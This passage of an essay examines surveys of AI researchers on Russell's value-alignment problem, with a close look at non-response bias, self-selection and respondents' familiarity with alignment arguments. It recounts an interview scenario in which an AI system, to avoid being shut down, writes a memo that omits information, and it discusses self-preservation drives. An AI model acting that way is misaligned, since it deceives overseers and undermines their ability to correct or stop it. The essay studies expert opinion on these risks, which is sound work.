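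The sampling frame's worst gap is probably at the companies that build the most advanced systems, because they publish less than they used to. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) cautions that the 2024 sample does not represent the AI industry as a whole. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025, some from universities and others from companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The academics were more skeptical that AI could set off explosive growth. People who expect such growth also expect less time to notice and fix a bad objective, so a survey made up mostly of academics could understate how seriously company researchers take the problem.

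How much this matters depends on what the reader wants to know. Suppose researchers at the leading companies make up 5 percent of the field, and 90 percent of them would call Russell's problem at least very important. Adding them to a sample where 54 percent say so would raise that share by less than 2 percentage points. But a reader who wants to know what those researchers think would learn very little from ESPAI.

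Everyone in the sampling frame has also chosen to work on AI. Sarma and colleagues warn that expert surveys may include too many people who are optimistic about the field's potential. It isn't obvious which way this would bias the answers to the Russell items. A researcher who expects AI to become very powerful has more reason to worry about its objectives than one who expects progress to stall, but she may also be confident that her field will solve its own problems.

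### What a 15 percent response rate allows

Of every 100 people AI Impacts reached in 2023, 15 answered. A random subset of respondents saw the Russell items, so we can apply the 54 percent who called the problem at least very important to all 15, which gives about 8 people. The true share among all 100 could be anywhere from 8 percent, if the other 85 all disagreed, to 93 percent, if they all agreed.

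These limits assume nothing about the people who didn't answer, and the range between them narrows slowly as the response rate rises. With twice the response rate, the true share could still lie anywhere from 16 to 86 percent. At a 60 percent response rate, which would be remarkable for a survey of this kind, the range would be 32 to 72 percent. Any narrower range requires an assumption about how respondents differ from those who didn't answer.

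One way to state that assumption is to say how much likelier people with a given view were to answer. Suppose researchers who consider the problem very important were twice as likely to respond as those who don't. Among 100 respondents, 54 hold the view and 46 do not, but the 54 represent only half as many people each. The true proportion is then 27 to 46, or 37 percent. In general,

true share = (s / r) / (s / r + 1 − s),

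where s is the share among respondents and r is how many times as likely people with the view were to answer.

| Answer in 2023 | r = 2/3 | r = 1 (as reported) | r = 1.5 | r = 2 | r = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least moderately important | 90% | 86% | 80% | 75% | 67% |
| At least very important | 64% | 54% | 44% | 37% | 28% |
| Harder or much harder than other problems | 67% | 57% | 47% | 40% | 31% |
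| More valuable to work on today | 40% | 31% | 23% | 18% | 13% |
| Safety research deserves more priority | 78% | 70% | 61% | 54% | 44% |

Modest differences in response rates could account for the two narrow majorities. The 54 percent would fall to 50 if people with that view were 17 percent more likely to answer than people without it, and the 57 percent would fall to 50 if the difference were 33 percent. But people who called the problem at least moderately important would have to be six times as likely to answer as everyone else before they were no longer a majority. For the safety-priority item, the figure is 2.3 times.

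Changes between rounds are more reliable than any single figure, provided the bias stays roughly the same. In 2016, 39 percent of respondents called the problem at least very important, and in 2022, 58 percent did. For non-response alone to explain this rise, r would have to have more than doubled between the two surveys, since (58/42) ÷ (39/61) is about 2.2. AI Impacts made some changes to its recruitment over that period, but they seem unlikely to have had so large an effect.

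### How large is the bias likely to be?

A public argument about who had answered the survey began in January 2024, in the comments on Grace's Effective Altruism Forum post *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024). A commenter called lilly argued that researchers who don't worry about AI may not have opened the survey and would probably have answered it differently. Lilly pointed out that the medical journals JAMA and the BMJ ask for response rates above 60 percent and 65 percent, respectively.

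Paul Christiano asked lilly to estimate how much more likely worried researchers were to answer the survey. Roughly 40 percent of respondents had given at least a 10 percent chance to extinction or something similarly bad. He calculated that if worried researchers had been three times as likely to answer, the true figure would be about 20 percent. He thought a threefold effect was implausible and even a twofold one would be surprising, because AI Impacts had told people only that the survey concerned progress in AI. He argued that if one loosely related opinion could double the response rate, many other traits should also have large effects, and they can't all be that strong at once.

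Christiano thought a factor of about 1.5 in either direction was more likely. This was roughly the size of the largest demographic differences AI Impacts had found, such as the one between academics and people in industry. Applying his factor to the importance item gives a range of 44 to 64 percent. The factor is an informed guess, since nobody has measured how response rates vary with opinions about Russell's problem.

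Lilly's evidence for a larger bias was a conversation with a computer science professor, who said the results didn't match what colleagues thought. Christiano had already written that the results were broadly consistent with his impressions of academic opinion. Both impressions are weak evidence, because people don't choose their friends and colleagues at random.

As a remedy, Lilly suggested inviting a random sample of perhaps 4,000 researchers and paying each respondent $100. Grace answered that she had tried $100 the year before and that it had, if anything, lowered the response rate. Lilly found this hard to believe and asked whether the difference was statistically significant. AI Impacts has since described a similar experiment, paying some people much more than $50, as a way to estimate the remaining bias.

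Another commenter, Joshua Blake, thought the survey was as good as anyone could reasonably expect, but wanted AI Impacts to correct for who had responded, though he expected the correction to make little difference. The usual method is weighting, which counts each answer from an underrepresented group more heavily. He also wished AI Impacts had asked respondents how much work they had done on AI safety, which would have helped assess the bias.

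### AI Impacts' defense and the Russell items

In its FAQ, AI Impacts mostly defends the median answer of a 5 percent chance of human extinction or something similar. That median is unusually hard to change because so many people answer in round numbers. AI Impacts supposes that the least concerned 5 percent of respondents left before the end, and that the least concerned 5 percent of the rest skipped the extinction question. The true median would then be the 45th percentile of the recorded answers, which is still 5 percent.

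The same assumptions would cut the 54 percent on the importance item to 49. Each missing skeptic lowers a percentage slightly, whereas a median can stay the same when many respondents give the same answer. AI Impacts' arguments therefore need to be checked separately for the Russell items, even where they hold for extinction.

#### A vague invitation

The invitation described the subject as "the future of AI progress" and did not mention risk. This reduces selection bias for the Russell items at least as much as for the extinction questions, since few people could have guessed that the survey would include a passage by Russell. However, the emails named some of the organizers and their affiliations and linked to earlier surveys, so anyone who recognized the names or followed the links could have worked out more about the survey's content.

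In 2022 Grace sent invitations with different combinations of logos, including those of Oxford and MIRI. Each combination had a response rate of 8 or 9 percent before further reminders. AI Impacts says this was not a careful experiment, because she was changing other parts of the invitation at the same time. The comparison also measured only how many people answered, so a MIRI logo could have attracted ten worried researchers and put off ten skeptical ones without changing the response rate.

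#### Payment and reminders

AI Impacts announced the 2023 survey in advance, offered $50 for answering, which it estimated took a median of 16 minutes, and sent at least four reminders. A busy researcher with no opinion about AI risk might answer for the money, so payment should weaken the link between researchers' views on any of the questions and whether they took part. Christiano agreed, but noted that payment might also attract more academics and junior staff.

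In the pilot study, payment raised the response rate substantially. Comparing the study's two random groups could also have shown whether payment changed the ratings, but at the full survey's response rate, only about 66 people in each group would have rated Russell's problem. That is too few to detect a difference smaller than about 17 points. AI Impacts also offered the reward to the unpaid group later.

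AI Impacts defends the 15 percent response rate as normal. It cites an analysis of 199 surveys in which the median rate was 26 percent, but surveys with more than 20,000 invitations could expect about 10 percent. Lilly objected that few of those surveys would have paid nearly as well. Saeri and colleagues got 20 percent from the 826 experts whose invitations they could track. These comparisons are a fair answer to anyone who calls the survey badly run, but they don't show whether its results are biased, since a survey with a typical response rate can still be biased.

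#### Researchers who cared too much or objected

AI Impacts accepts that people who work on AI safety were probably more likely to take part, and that a few wrote to check that their colleagues had been invited. It argues that there are too few safety researchers to matter. Only 10.3 percent of respondents said that the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines had been a particular interest, and not all of those respondents would work on safety.

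This argument applies fairly well to the question about Russell's problem. If all of that 10.3 percent called the problem at least very important and were twice as likely to answer as everyone else, correcting for this would lower the share who called it at least very important from 54 percent to between 51 and 52 percent.

Some people also decline surveys because of their opinions. In 2024 AI Impacts gave those who declined a link where they could say why. Only 12 people used it, and 2 of them wanted to prevent consequences they expected from the research, such as campaigns to slow AI down or a shift of attention from present risks to long-term ones. AI Impacts writes that such people might make up about 10 percent of non-respondents, though it doubts the figure is that high. Even at 10 percent, it says, the effect on the results would be small.

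That is right for the extinction median. On the importance question, if a tenth of the people who didn't respond had refused for such reasons and none of them considered the problem very important, the true share would be about 49 percent. The 5-point error is small, but a writer could no longer say "most researchers".

#### Comparing respondents with the rest

Grace and colleagues looked up public information on random samples of 369 people who responded in 2023 and 589 who didn't.

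| Group | Response compared with others |
|---|---|
| People working in industry | 61% |
| Women | 66% |
| Authors with at least 1,000 citations | 69% |
| People in Asia, or with undergraduate degrees from there | 84% |

The journal article gives the share of women among respondents as 66 percent of their share among non-respondents, while the FAQ gives the same figure as a percentage of the base rate. With a 15 percent response rate, the two readings differ by only about 4 points.

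Correcting these gaps would change the results on the Russell items only slightly. Women made up about one in ten of each group, so even if their ratings differed from men's by 20 points, correcting the imbalance would change the total by less than a point. People with Asian undergraduate degrees made up about 39 percent of respondents who gave an HLMI forecast and whose region was known, compared with about 46 percent in a representative sample. A 20-point difference in their ratings would change the total by about 1.5 points. If a third of non-respondents worked in industry, the same difference between industry researchers and others would change it by about 2 points.

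AI Impacts observes that respondents educated in Asia expected HLMI sooner and gave higher extinction estimates, so a balanced sample would show slightly more concern. A balanced sample might also rate value alignment as more important, since researchers with Asian degrees rated it higher than Europeans or North Americans did in the 2019 survey by Zhang and colleagues.

The comparison can rule out a large bias from gender, career stage or region, but it can't detect one from opinion alone. Two professors of the same age at the same university may disagree about Russell's argument, and AI Impacts couldn't tell from public records whether one of them ignored its email because of their view.

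Other parts of the defense concern only extinction. AI Impacts points out that the median is at least 5 percent in every region it checked, in both universities and industry, and among respondents who had thought little about the topic. It has not published the same breakdowns for the Russell items.

### People who left early or skipped a question

Another 492 people opened the 2023 survey and left without answering anything. They could see at most three pages before the software required an answer, and only the third page mentioned human extinction. They had not reached the Russell passage, so they can't have left because of it, though some may have disliked what they saw of the survey. Counting them among the respondents would lower the 54 percent to 46 if none of them considered Russell's problem very important, and raise it to 61 if all of them did.

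In 2023, 95 percent of the people who started the survey finished it, so few skeptics could have quit when the questions turned to risk. The half who rated the eleven scenarios first also saw many everyday dangers among them, so they would not have thought the survey was about doomsday.

That reassurance does not extend to 2022, when only 536 of 738 respondents, or 73 percent, finished the survey, according to Grace and colleagues. In the worst case, all 202 who left missed the Russell items and would have rated the problem lower than "very important", which would make the 2022 share about 42 percent instead of 58. That is still slightly above the 39 percent for 2016, but most of the rise between those rounds would disappear, and the ratings would have gone up after 2022 instead of staying level. This assumption is extreme, and people often leave a survey unfinished just because they run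 out of time. Even so, the 2022 figures deserve somewhat less trust than those from 2023.

Skipped questions affect the results even less. In the AI Impacts counts, 48 fewer people answered the question about difficulty than the one about importance. If all 48 thought the problem no harder than others in AI, the share calling it harder would fall from 57 to 55 percent.

### A survey of people who came to hear about the danger

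Self-selection can be much stronger. On March 11, 2026, Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, gave a public talk at Harvard on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his book with Eliezer Yudkowsky. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him on stage and raised counterarguments. Soares and Kestin surveyed the audience before and after, using a question adapted from ESPAI, and published the results in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*.

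| | ESPAI 2023, general extinction question | Harvard audience, before the talk |
|---|---|---|
| Who could answer | Authors at six AI venues | People who came to the talk |
| Response rate | 15% | About 72% (129 of roughly 180) |
| Added assumption | None | AI companies proceed "largely unimpeded by external intervention" |
| Form of the answer | Any percentage | One of seven ranges |
| Median | 5% | 40–60% |
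| Mean | 16.2% | 50.5% |

The Harvard averages cover the 89 people whose answers from before and after the event could be matched. Only 8 of them were faculty or academic researchers. About half worked outside universities, many in non-scientific jobs, and 13 were retired.

Kestin and Soares give several reasons why the two surveys aren't comparable. The audience had chosen to attend an event with an alarming title, and the added assumption may have pushed estimates up. More than two years of rapid progress in AI also separated the surveys. The ranges may have mattered too, because an unsure person can settle on the middle one, described as "roughly a coin flip". The tenfold gap between the medians therefore does not measure the effect of self-selection.

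Another question gives a better idea of how much attendance depended on people's views. Before the talk, 93 percent of the audience agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. In a 2024 survey of 273 Harvard undergraduates, about 40 percent agreed with the same statement. If the two groups came from the same population and nobody's opinion had changed, people who agreed would have been about 20 times as likely to attend as those who didn't. Only 4 of the 89 were undergraduates, so the true factor could be quite different. If the audience is instead compared with American voters, 70 percent of whom agreed in 2023, the factor is about 6.

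Those factors are far above the 1.5 to 3 that Christiano considered for ESPAI, because people who attend an evening talk on human extinction have usually decided that the subject is worth hearing about. A researcher who gets an email about AI progress with an offer of $50 has much less information when deciding whether to respond. The Harvard result shows how far self-selection can distort an average, but it is not evidence that ESPAI is similarly distorted.

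The Harvard survey also shows the risk of judging a survey by its response rate. It would have met JAMA's standard because most of the people in the room answered, but selection had already occurred when people decided whether to come.

After the event, the audience's median estimate rose to the 60–80 percent range. Among the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject before, 60 percent raised their estimates and nobody lowered theirs. None of the 10 self-described experts raised theirs, and 2 lowered them. These comparisons exclude 40 people who answered only before the talk. If listeners who found Soares unconvincing were more likely to skip the second questionnaire, the talk changed fewer minds than the results suggest.

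## What respondents know about the argument

Even if every author at NeurIPS had answered ESPAI, the results would still depend on what those authors know. Researchers who train systems have probably seen a badly written reward go wrong and can judge how hard it is to write a good one. But to judge whether a far more capable system would resist correction, they must reason about machines that nobody had built when the surveys began. Whether people would catch a bad objective in time depends on how companies and governments behave, and estimating the probability of the outcome takes forecasting skill.

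A paper at a leading conference is good evidence that its author understands machine learning, but weak evidence of those other abilities. Grace and colleagues acknowledge that experts often forecast poorly even in their own subjects, but add that the average of many noisy guesses can still be fairly accurate.

Averaging removes only the errors that differ from person to person. For a question with a right answer, such as when HLMI will arrive,

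average answer = right answer + b + (e₁ + e₂ + … + e_N) / N,

where b is an error that everyone shares and e₁ to e_N are individual errors. With the 1,714 forecasts of HLMI in 2023, averaging makes the individual part about 41 times smaller (the square root of 1,714) if those errors are independent, but leaves b unchanged. If most respondents have never met the main arguments about a subject, surveying more of them won't help.

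### How much thought respondents had given the subject

ESPAI asks respondents how much thought they have given "to social impacts of smarter-than-human machines". AI Impacts attached an example to each of the five answer options.

| Answer | Example |
|---|---|
| Very little | "I can't remember thinking about this." |
| A little | "It has come up in conversation a few times" |
| A moderate amount | "I read something about it now and again" |
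| A lot | "I have thought enough to have my own views on the topic" |
| A great deal | "This has been a particular interest of mine" |

In 2023, 10.3 percent chose "a great deal". On a similar question about when HLMI will be developed, 7.6 percent did.

The figure on the extinction questions was 9 percent for respondents who had thought more and 5 percent for those who had thought less. But on the question about the long-run effects of HLMI, both groups gave an extremely bad outcome a median of 5 percent. Those who had thought more were also slightly more hopeful, giving an extremely good outcome a median of 15 percent, compared with 10 percent for those who had thought less.

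The table with Grace and colleagues' doubtful 71 percent also shows only 41 percent of those who had thought more giving an extremely good outcome more than a 10 percent chance. That is impossible if the group's median was 15 percent. Swapping the column headings would fix the figures for good outcomes but not those for bad ones, so it is safer to rely on the medians.

AI Impacts answers the charge of self-selection by pointing to the 5 percent median among respondents who had thought little about the subject, a figure that enthusiasts can't have produced. This is a good reply, but it also means that the 5 percent is partly the first reaction of people who had discussed the subject a few times at most.

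The item measures interest better than knowledge. A respondent who has spent years thinking about how such machines would affect wages can truthfully answer "a great deal" even if they have never considered a misspecified objective.

### Whose misunderstandings?

Grace and colleagues report that ESPAI's question about how far misunderstandings explain other people's worries drew similar answers in 2022 and 2023.

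| Answer | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Almost entirely | 11% | 11% |
| To a large extent | 48% | 44% |
| Somewhat | 25% | 29% |
| Not much | 14% | 15% |
| Hardly at all | 3% | 2% |

In 2023, 86 percent of respondents called Russell's problem at least moderately important. Since 55 percent chose one of the first two answers here, presumably at least 41 percent would give both opinions if asked both questions.

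The two opinions are compatible, because a researcher can dismiss the fear that chatbots will become conscious and hate us, and still worry about badly written objectives. Grace and colleagues suggest that respondents were thinking of the general public's concerns, which would make the answers easy to reconcile. They would be harder to reconcile if respondents also meant the concerns of colleagues such as Russell, but the question doesn't specify whose concerns it is about.

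It also covers only misunderstanding of AI research that makes the public worry too much, so a respondent who thinks such misunderstanding makes the public worry too little can't report this. The answers don't show whether respondents understand the arguments they attribute to confusion.

### Familiarity with alignment terms

Severin Field tested familiarity more directly in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* He emailed 1,090 people, most of them NeurIPS authors, and got 111 responses. He also invited about 100 doctoral students, about 20 LinkedIn contacts, and safety researchers from the ERA fellowship in Cambridge, which funded his work.

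Respondents rated how well they knew four terms from alignment research: the alignment problem, instrumental convergence, scalable oversight (ways of supervising systems more capable than people), and coherent extrapolated volition (the proposal that AI should pursue what humanity would want if people were wiser and better informed).

| Term | Knew it well or fairly well | Had never heard of it, or had only heard of it |
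|---|---|---|
| AI alignment problem | 47% | 33% |
| Scalable oversight | 23% | 58% |
| Instrumental convergence | 21% | 63% |
| Coherent extrapolated volition | 8% | 77% |

Field writes in his abstract that only 21 percent of respondents had heard of instrumental convergence, but according to his results, 21 percent is the share who knew it well or fairly well.

These figures are less striking than they look, because 43 percent were just as unfamiliar with empirical risk minimization, a basic idea in machine-learning theory. People can also know an idea without knowing its name. Fifty-one percent agreed that drives for self-preservation and control will emerge in sufficiently advanced AI systems, which is close to what instrumental convergence predicts. The safety researchers knew the machine-learning terms slightly less well than the other respondents did.

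#### Two clusters of opinion

Field found that people who expected future AI systems to be tools without goals of their own also tended to think that catastrophic risks are overstated and that we can always turn off a system that behaves badly. He calls this view "AI as a controllable tool". People with the opposite view, "AI as an uncontrollable agent", expect self-preservation to emerge and think technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophe.

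Correlations between opinions do not show that researchers form two camps, because they would also appear if researchers were spread evenly between the two views. Many respondents must have held mixed views, since 77 percent agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks and 43 percent agreed that such risks are generally overstated. If everyone rated both statements, at least 20 percent agreed with both.

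#### What the correlation can show

People who knew more about instrumental convergence were less likely to call catastrophic risks overstated. The correlation was −0.23, where 0 means no linear relationship and −1 a perfect inverse one, so familiarity accounts for about 5 percent of the variation in opinion. With 111 people, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about −0.40 to −0.05.

A few safety researchers could be responsible for most of this. Their average ratings in Field's results are all multiples of one seventh, which suggests that there were seven of them, out of roughly 86 people whose jobs he recorded. They averaged 1.57 out of 5 on whether the risks are overstated, which implies about 3.27 for everyone else. A gap between two groups produces a correlation of

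r = p(1 − p) × d₁ × d₂ / (s₁ × s₂),

even if familiarity and opinion are unrelated within each group. Here p is the smaller group's share of the sample, d₁ and d₂ are the gaps between the groups' averages on the two ratings, and s₁ and s₂ are the standard deviations of those ratings. Field reports a standard deviation of 1.19 for the opinion. If we assume that the safety researchers scored 2 points higher on familiarity, and that its standard deviation was 1.3, the result is about −0.16. Seven people who study alignment for a living would then account for roughly 70 percent of the correlation.

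The difference was larger on whether we can always turn off a badly behaved system. Only 15 percent of those familiar with scalable oversight agreed that we can, compared with 41 percent of the rest. But the familiar group had only about 25 members and probably included most of the safety researchers.

Field concludes that some skepticism may come from unfamiliarity with the research rather than disagreement with its premises. That may be true of some respondents, but a one-time survey can't show that learning the terms would change their minds.

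### When researchers could argue back

Vael Gates led interviews with 97 machine-learning researchers in February and March 2022. Ninety-two were selected from people who had submitted papers to NeurIPS or ICML in 2021, nearly the same pool that ESPAI drew on a few months later. Unlike ESPAI respondents, the interviewees could raise objections, and they heard the arguments about wrong objectives and self-protection separately.

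The interviewer asked respondents to imagine an AI system running a company, with instructions to maximize profit without exploiting people, running out of money or causing side effects. Respondents then judged the argument that highly intelligent systems "will fail to optimize exactly what their designers intended", and that this is dangerous.

In the example for the second argument, the system learns that its plans fail when people shut it down. Because it needs human approval, it writes a memo that leaves out some information. Researchers judged whether highly intelligent systems would have an incentive to avoid being shut off or limited, and whether this would be dangerous.

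| | Wrong objectives | Avoiding shutdown |
|---|---|---|
| Answered | 95 | 91 |
| Called the argument valid at some point | 55 (58%) | 55 (60%) |
| Called it invalid at some point | 58 (61%) | 51 (56%) |
| Must have done both | at least 18 | at least 15 |

The analysis counts anyone who ever called an argument valid as accepting it. If we count only people who never called it invalid, at most 39 percent accepted the argument about objectives and 44 percent the one about shutdown. Among the 68 academics who judged both, 44 percent accepted both at some point.

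In the 2022 ESPAI, 82 percent called Russell's problem at least moderately important, well above even the more generous 58 percent. Part of the gap must come from the wording of the questions, since "valid" and "dangerous" set a stricter test than "at least moderately important." But the interviews also suggest that some agreement with the passage would weaken once people thought of objections. These numbers are rough, because one person sorted most of the answers into categories and nobody checked all of them.

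#### Why people rejected the arguments

Many who rejected the argument about objectives expected engineers to solve such problems in the normal course of development, or to catch them in testing before release. Others thought designers wouldn't write an objective that caused the problem. Some said that alignment doesn't have to be perfect, or that people have alignment problems too and society copes with them. The most common objections to the shutdown argument were that designers would avoid creating such incentives and that humans or other AI systems would monitor the AI. Seventeen respondents considered misuse a bigger problem.

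LeCun made several of these objections to Russell in 2019. Alignment researchers have replies to them, which the skeptics may not have heard. Still, the skeptics were disputing the argument itself rather than the killer-robot scenario familiar from films.

Specialty may matter too. Thirty percent of the 19 researchers in reinforcement learning, where people train systems by rewarding them, rejected the argument about objectives, compared with 57 percent of the 19 in computer vision. The two groups were much closer on the shutdown argument, which 42 and 47 percent rejected, respectively. We would expect this pattern if experience with faulty rewards makes the argument about objectives more convincing, but the groups are too small to rule out chance.

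#### Accepting the argument without working on it

The interviewer asked some people whether they would work on alignment. Fifty of those who answered had also judged the argument about objectives. Among them, 68 percent of those who accepted the argument said no, as did 69 percent of those who didn't. Some said they had other skills and priorities, and others wanted to see examples of the danger in current systems. Nearly all of the 13 who were interested said they would first need to learn more, or would need a more specific research question or better incentives.

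This helps explain why so many ESPAI respondents call the problem important but not more valuable to work on than other problems. The comparison probably makes the skeptics look better than it should, though, because the interviewer tended not to ask people who had rejected the arguments.

### Company and academic researchers

In 2025, Field and colleagues held 25 interviews about AI systems that automate AI research. Everyone interviewed at the leading companies had engaged with the idea of AI improving itself and reported discussing it regularly at work, while academics had often given it little thought. The interviews didn't measure opinions on value alignment, but they show that two groups of able researchers can come to know different things.

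Company researchers said they had watched capabilities grow from the inside and had seen earlier objections fail, an experience academics couldn't have had with unreleased models. One academic said that raising the subject could get a person "derided for being a bit of a crackpot", and a professor described skepticism as part of academic culture, where someone who doesn't criticize seems not to know enough.

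Self-selection and financial incentives could also explain the companies' views. Participants at the companies noted that "deep believers" often leave academia to join them, so belief may come before inside knowledge. More skeptical participants pointed out that companies want to impress investors, which gives them a reason to exaggerate what their systems can do.

Despite this division, 20 of the 25 participants called automated AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. The sample was far from random. Of 182 people invited, 25 agreed to take part, and 10 of those came through professional contacts or other participants' recommendations.

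### Does knowledge produce concern?

Learning about the argument could make people more concerned if it is sound but takes time to understand. A researcher who first thinks "just switch it off" might change her mind after learning why a system could have a reason to prevent that. But people could equally learn about the argument because they are already concerned, as the audience in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* probably did. Grace and colleagues accept that their figures on prior thought fit either explanation.

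Gates's interviews partly test whether ignorance is the main cause of skepticism, because 59 percent of the researchers had not heard of AI alignment. Thirty of these people, or about 53 percent, accepted the argument about objectives when they heard it, compared with about 63 percent of those who already knew of alignment. The margin of error on that difference is around 20 points, so prior exposure may have made no difference. If ignorance were the main cause, the gap should probably have been larger. However, people who have heard of a field may still know little about it, and those who had heard of alignment were also more likely to accept the shutdown argument.

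Gates's team wrote to 86 of the researchers about five months later, and 82 replied. Fifty-one percent reported a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 15 percent had taken some new action at work. About 60 percent of those who had not accepted the argument about objectives reported a lasting effect, compared with about 45 percent of those who had. The team didn't ask in which direction their beliefs had moved.

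Field ran the only randomized test among these studies. His respondents rated nine statements about AI, read one of four short texts and then rated the statements again. The texts were:

- an excerpt from Russell's "Of Myths and Moonshine"
- Bill Joy's essay *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us*, on the dangers of several technologies
- part of Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*, a vivid account of the near future
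- a *WIRED* article on AI misuse that mentioned neither artificial general intelligence nor threats to human existence

Ratings moved slightly toward concern, but Field found that no text had a significant effect. Readers found Russell's excerpt the most plausible and convincing of the four. Some participants complained that their text extrapolated naively from trends. Field also reports Gates's finding that machine-learning researchers prefer technical material by people in their own field to more philosophical writing. Russell's excerpt fits only part of that description, so its success may be partly due to his reputation.

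The test is evidence against the claim that a few minutes with Russell's text transforms researchers' general views on AI risk. It can't rule out a moderate effect, because only 87 people got past the reading, or about 22 per text. With groups that small, the margin of error on the difference between two average ratings would be about 0.7 points on the five-point scale, though comparing each person's answers before and after should be more precise. The test also can't show what a year of study would do, since the reading took only five minutes.

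A stronger test would start with researchers who have thought little about the subject. A random half would spend several hours reading the best arguments for and against Russell's position, and everyone would answer the Russell items a few months later. If the readers were more concerned than the others, knowledge would be causing at least some of the concern. If the two groups gave the same answers, the link between familiarity and concern would more likely reflect who chooses to read about AI risk.
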